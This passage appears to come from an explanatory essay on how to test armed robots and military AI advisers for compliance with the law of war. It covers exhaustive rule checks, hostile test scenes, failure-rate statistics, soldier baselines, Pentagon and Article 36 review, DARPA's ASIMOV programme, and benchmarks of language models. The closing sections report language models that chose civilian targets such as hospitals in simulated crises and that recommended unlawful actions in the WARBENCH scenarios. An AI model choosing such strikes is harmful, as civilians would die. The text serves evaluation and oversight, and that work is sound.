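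Lawyers could do the same for a governor. They might write "an attack on a hospital stays blocked unless the enemy has misused that hospital and ignored a warning", and the checker would test this statement against every combination of the other facts. This would expose a formula that lifts one hospital's protection because the enemy has misused another, but only if somebody thought to include two hospitals in the model. Nallur similarly objected that model checking assumes the designers foresaw the context in which the machine would operate.

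Testers can also use an exhaustive check to find which facts matter most. For each of the 65,536 combinations, a program can flip one fact at a time, about a million cases in all, and record every flip that turns a refusal into permission to fire. In the funeral scene, changing "near a cultural landmark" to false might allow the robot to fire, while changing "the target is identified" to false would not. Testers can then spend most of their time on the facts where a perception error could kill someone.

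Researchers are extending these methods. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, much as the governor does, and have model-checked an unmanned aircraft, accounting for changing surroundings and other agents. But *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) judged that full formal verification of complete, complex systems was probably unrealistic, partly because some components do not work with symbols. An armed robot's recognition software is one such component.

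### What a simulated scene leaves out

The Georgia Tech flights did not test perception because the simulator supplied the labels. Dennis and Fisher proposed in their 2018 survey that engineers verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Separate tests make faults easier to trace, but a robot also needs to be tested with both parts together, on scenes where the evidence is poor. The convoy flight could become such a test with a few additions.

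| Addition | Change to the convoy flight | What the test would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The drone receives camera and radar recordings in place of labels | Whether the software finds the trucks, and whether its confidence drops when it should |
| Clutter | Civilian lorries of the same model share the road, and dust hides the taxi | Whether the robot attacks the wrong vehicles or overlooks people nearby |
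| Deception | The enemy drapes camouflage netting over a civilian lorry to draw fire | Whether a cheap trick turns a refusal into a shot |
| Unlisted protected site | A clinic opened yesterday in a private house, and no map shows it | Whether the governor treats a missing fact as "no clinic" |
| Surrender | The drivers climb out with raised hands as the drone nears its release point | Whether the robot notices in time and holds fire |

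Computer-generated images are cheap to produce and can show scenes too dangerous to stage. However, recognition software may do better on them than on real footage, for instance because the simulator draws every red cross clean and facing the camera. Testers therefore need some recorded footage and field trials to check whether results in simulation predict results in the real world.

People other than the robot's designers should write the scenes. Designers tend to write scenes in the terms of their own rules, so a team whose rule mentions landmarks will include a landmark and label it as one. They are unlikely to think of the clinic in a private house, for the same reason their rules may not cover it. Military lawyers, medics who have run field hospitals, people who have lived through a war, and a hostile team assigned only to make the robot shoot wrongly would think of different things.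 They should keep their scenes secret until the test, because designers who know the scenes can adjust the software to pass them. After the designers correct a failure, the scene that exposed it can still be used to check that the fault has not come back, but it is no longer independent evidence.

Nallur found that builders of ethical machines tend to validate them on dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies. Dilemmas make poor tests for a weapon because people disagree about the right answer. They also miss most of the errors that worry critics of armed robots, such as shooting a farmer, where the act is clearly wrong and the difficulty is recognising that the person is a farmer.

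Someone has to decide the right answer to each scene before the run, or the testers may end up justifying whatever the robot did. A panel of lawyers can do this for most scenes about hospitals or surrender. Officers and academic experts have disagreed widely about proportionality, so for those scenes the testers should grade only the ones on which the panel agrees and report the rest separately.

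### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose that each test run is an independent random draw from the scenes the robot will meet, and that it fails with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

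For two runs, p is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78. So even if the two published flights had been random samples, they would not have ruled out a governor that failed 78% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each failure during testing raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1%, to 473 after one failure and 628 after two. Designers who correct the fault cannot simply add new runs to the old total, because the earlier runs tested different software.

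Nor is 1% obviously low. If a fleet of drones makes 1,000 decisions a day, it allows ten failures daily.

### Why battlefield scenes are not a random sample

The arithmetic assumes that testers draw scenes at random from a complete collection, but nobody has one for the next war. Testers use the places, seasons and enemies they know.

Scenes also come in clusters. Suppose testers film ten villages and make 30 variations of each by moving the vehicles around, for a total of 300 runs. A robot that misreads one village will probably misread most of its variations. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. If m is 30 and r is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. Even if the robot passes every run, its true failure rate could still be nearly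 7%, compared with the 1% limit given by the simple formula.

The enemy is a bigger problem because he chooses many of the scenes. A robot might fail in only one scene out of 1,000, when a lorry carries a particular pattern of netting. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every lorry in the district, and the failure rate there may approach 100%. In tests of deliberate deception, testers should report how much time and knowledge the hostile team needed to find a failure, as well as how many scenes the robot passed.

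An army can still make narrower claims by dividing the intended use into conditions and testing each one separately. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three classes of target make 60 combinations, and 299 clean runs in each come to 17,940. That is feasible in simulation but hardly in the field. A reasonable plan would run the full set in simulation and repeat a small random sample of it with real robots. If the field results are clearly worse, as they were for the Bristol robot, the simulated runs cannot support the claim.

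### What "better than soldiers" would require

Testing Arkin's hypothesis that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers requires measuring both on the same scenes, and he had no measurements for robots.

Tests must count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful shots, because a robot that never fires commits no wrongful shots. Here are invented results for 1,000 scenes. Firing would be unlawful in half of them, and in the other half the attack is lawful and the commander has ordered it.

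| | Wrongful shots (of 500) | Wrongful refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20 | 50 |
| Robot with a governor | 5 | 200 |
| Robot that never fires | 0 | 500 |

Let a wrongful shot count w times as much as a wrongful refusal. The robot with a governor does better than the soldiers when

5w + 200 < 20w + 50, which means w > 10

The robot wins at a weight of 19, which matches a 95% threshold, and loses at a weight of 4. Above 60, the robot that never fires is the best of the three. Anyone who calls a robot "better" has therefore chosen a weight, even if only by ignoring refusals.

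The mix of scenes matters as much. If there are 19 groups of civilians for every lawful target, then at the same error rates the soldiers would make about 38 wrongful shots and 5 wrongful refusals per 1,000 encounters, and the robot about 10 and 20. The robot then does better if a wrongful shot counts more than roughly half as much as a wrongful refusal. Testers should publish the two error rates separately so that a commander can apply them to the mission at hand.

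Showing that a robot makes fewer errors than soldiers takes more runs than showing that its error rate is low. If soldiers shoot wrongly in 4% of the no-fire scenes and the robot does so in 2%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 1,100 such scenes for the soldiers and about 1,100 for the robot.

A fair human baseline is also hard to get. Soldiers in a simulator know that nobody will die and that they are in no danger, so the test leaves out much of the fear and anger that Arkin expected robots to avoid. Records from real wars reflect those emotions, but they contain only reported incidents and seldom count the occasions on which soldiers held fire. The proper comparison is with the people the robot would replace, because a drone crew that has watched a house for a week with a lawyer on call will make different mistakes from a patrol under fire.

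### What states require now

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software and for realistic trials, to show that a system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The system must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask its operator. Later changes to the system require further testing. These requirements come close to the list of additions to the convoy flight, since an adaptive adversary is one who uses deception. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, number of runs or comparison with soldiers, so programme managers have to supply those themselves. The update that the White House ordered in June may change this.

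Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol separately requires states that have joined it to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 prescribes no testing method and does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence a review relied on.

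The words "in some or all circumstances" suit test results because they allow reviewers to judge a robot separately for different conditions. Reviewers could find it lawful against tanks in uninhabited desert in clear weather, but unlawful in towns or snow until someone produces evidence for those conditions. The robot's software could then prohibit attacks outside the approved conditions.

Updates are harder to handle. If engineers change one rule, an exhaustive check and a set of lawyers' test scenes will reveal most of the consequences. But retraining the recognition software may change any of its labels and confidence scores, so the earlier results on sensor data no longer apply. A cautious reviewer would treat a retrained robot as a modified weapon and ask for all the sensor tests to be repeated.

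### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is trying to fill part of this gap. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes a programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to perform in it. ASIMOV stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. In its call for proposals, DARPA also asked for a breakdown of the values involved, evaluation methods and a prototype evaluation system.

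A success rate means little without a separate measure of how difficult the test was. A robot that is right 99% of the time about tanks in a desert may be worse than one that is right 90% of the time in a crowded market.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. One of them, worth $8 million, went to CoVar, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, writes that the programme lasts 24 months in two phases, and compares its purpose to that of the technology readiness levels engineers have used since the 1970s. On that schedule, the work would finish around the end of 2026. The announcements describe aims, contractors and funding but give no scores for any weapon or governor, so a designer cannot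 yet use them to judge a system.

### Tests of language models on targeting law

The most detailed recent figures come from tests of language models, which armies are considering as advisers to commanders. These models differ greatly from an ethical governor, but testing them raises the same design problems.

The easiest test is to ask for something plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90%, and the best refused over 98%. By the formula above, even refusing all 322 requests would only show a failure rate below about 1% for requests this blatant, and real unlawful orders are rarely so obvious.

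Drinkall simulated crises in which models chose their own targets. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. With 30 runs per model, Gemini's rate represents only five runs, and its true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 35%. Half of the menu options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledged may have encouraged aggression.

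Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH* from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had experts in military law review each scenario. Nine models then proposed a course of action for each one.

| Model | Type | Lawful recommendations | Legal constraints it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large, closed | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Large, closed | 88.5% | 84.1% |
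| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large, closed | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small, runs on a laptop | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The values in the two columns fall together, and Li and colleagues concluded that models broke the law mainly because they did not recognise that a rule applied. A governor is likely to have the same weakness, since it cannot break a rule once it has correctly recorded that the rule's condition is true. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

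Three of the results bear on how to test an armed robot. The first is that heavy compression, which engineers often use to fit a model on a small computer, cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. Testers should therefore examine the exact software the robot will use, running on the robot's own computer.

Models also make worse decisions when information is missing or contradictory. When the researchers deleted 40% of the sentences in a scenario, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a 0 to 1 scale, and when they deleted 60% it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. The models generally fell back on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, rather than becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. A governor that holds fire when facts are unknown is much safer in this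 respect, provided its designers have actually built it that way.

The scoring also needs testing. Three of the nine language models under test also judged the answers, using checklists that experts in military law had written. On a sample of 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with the human experts in two to four cases. That error is about as large as the gap between the first and third models in the table, so the ranking near the top is uncertain. Without the checklists, the judges' average agreement with the experts fell from about 90% to about 73%.

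Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can now do. Drinkall noted that his own study had no baseline for acceptable behaviour, and more accurate models would not supply one. He suggested comparing the models' choices of target with people's. *WARBENCH* reports no scores for human officers either, so it is unclear whether 92% is better or worse than an army manages today. Officers could work through the same 136 scenarios under the same time limits, and judges could score all the answers with the same checklists without knowing which came from machines.
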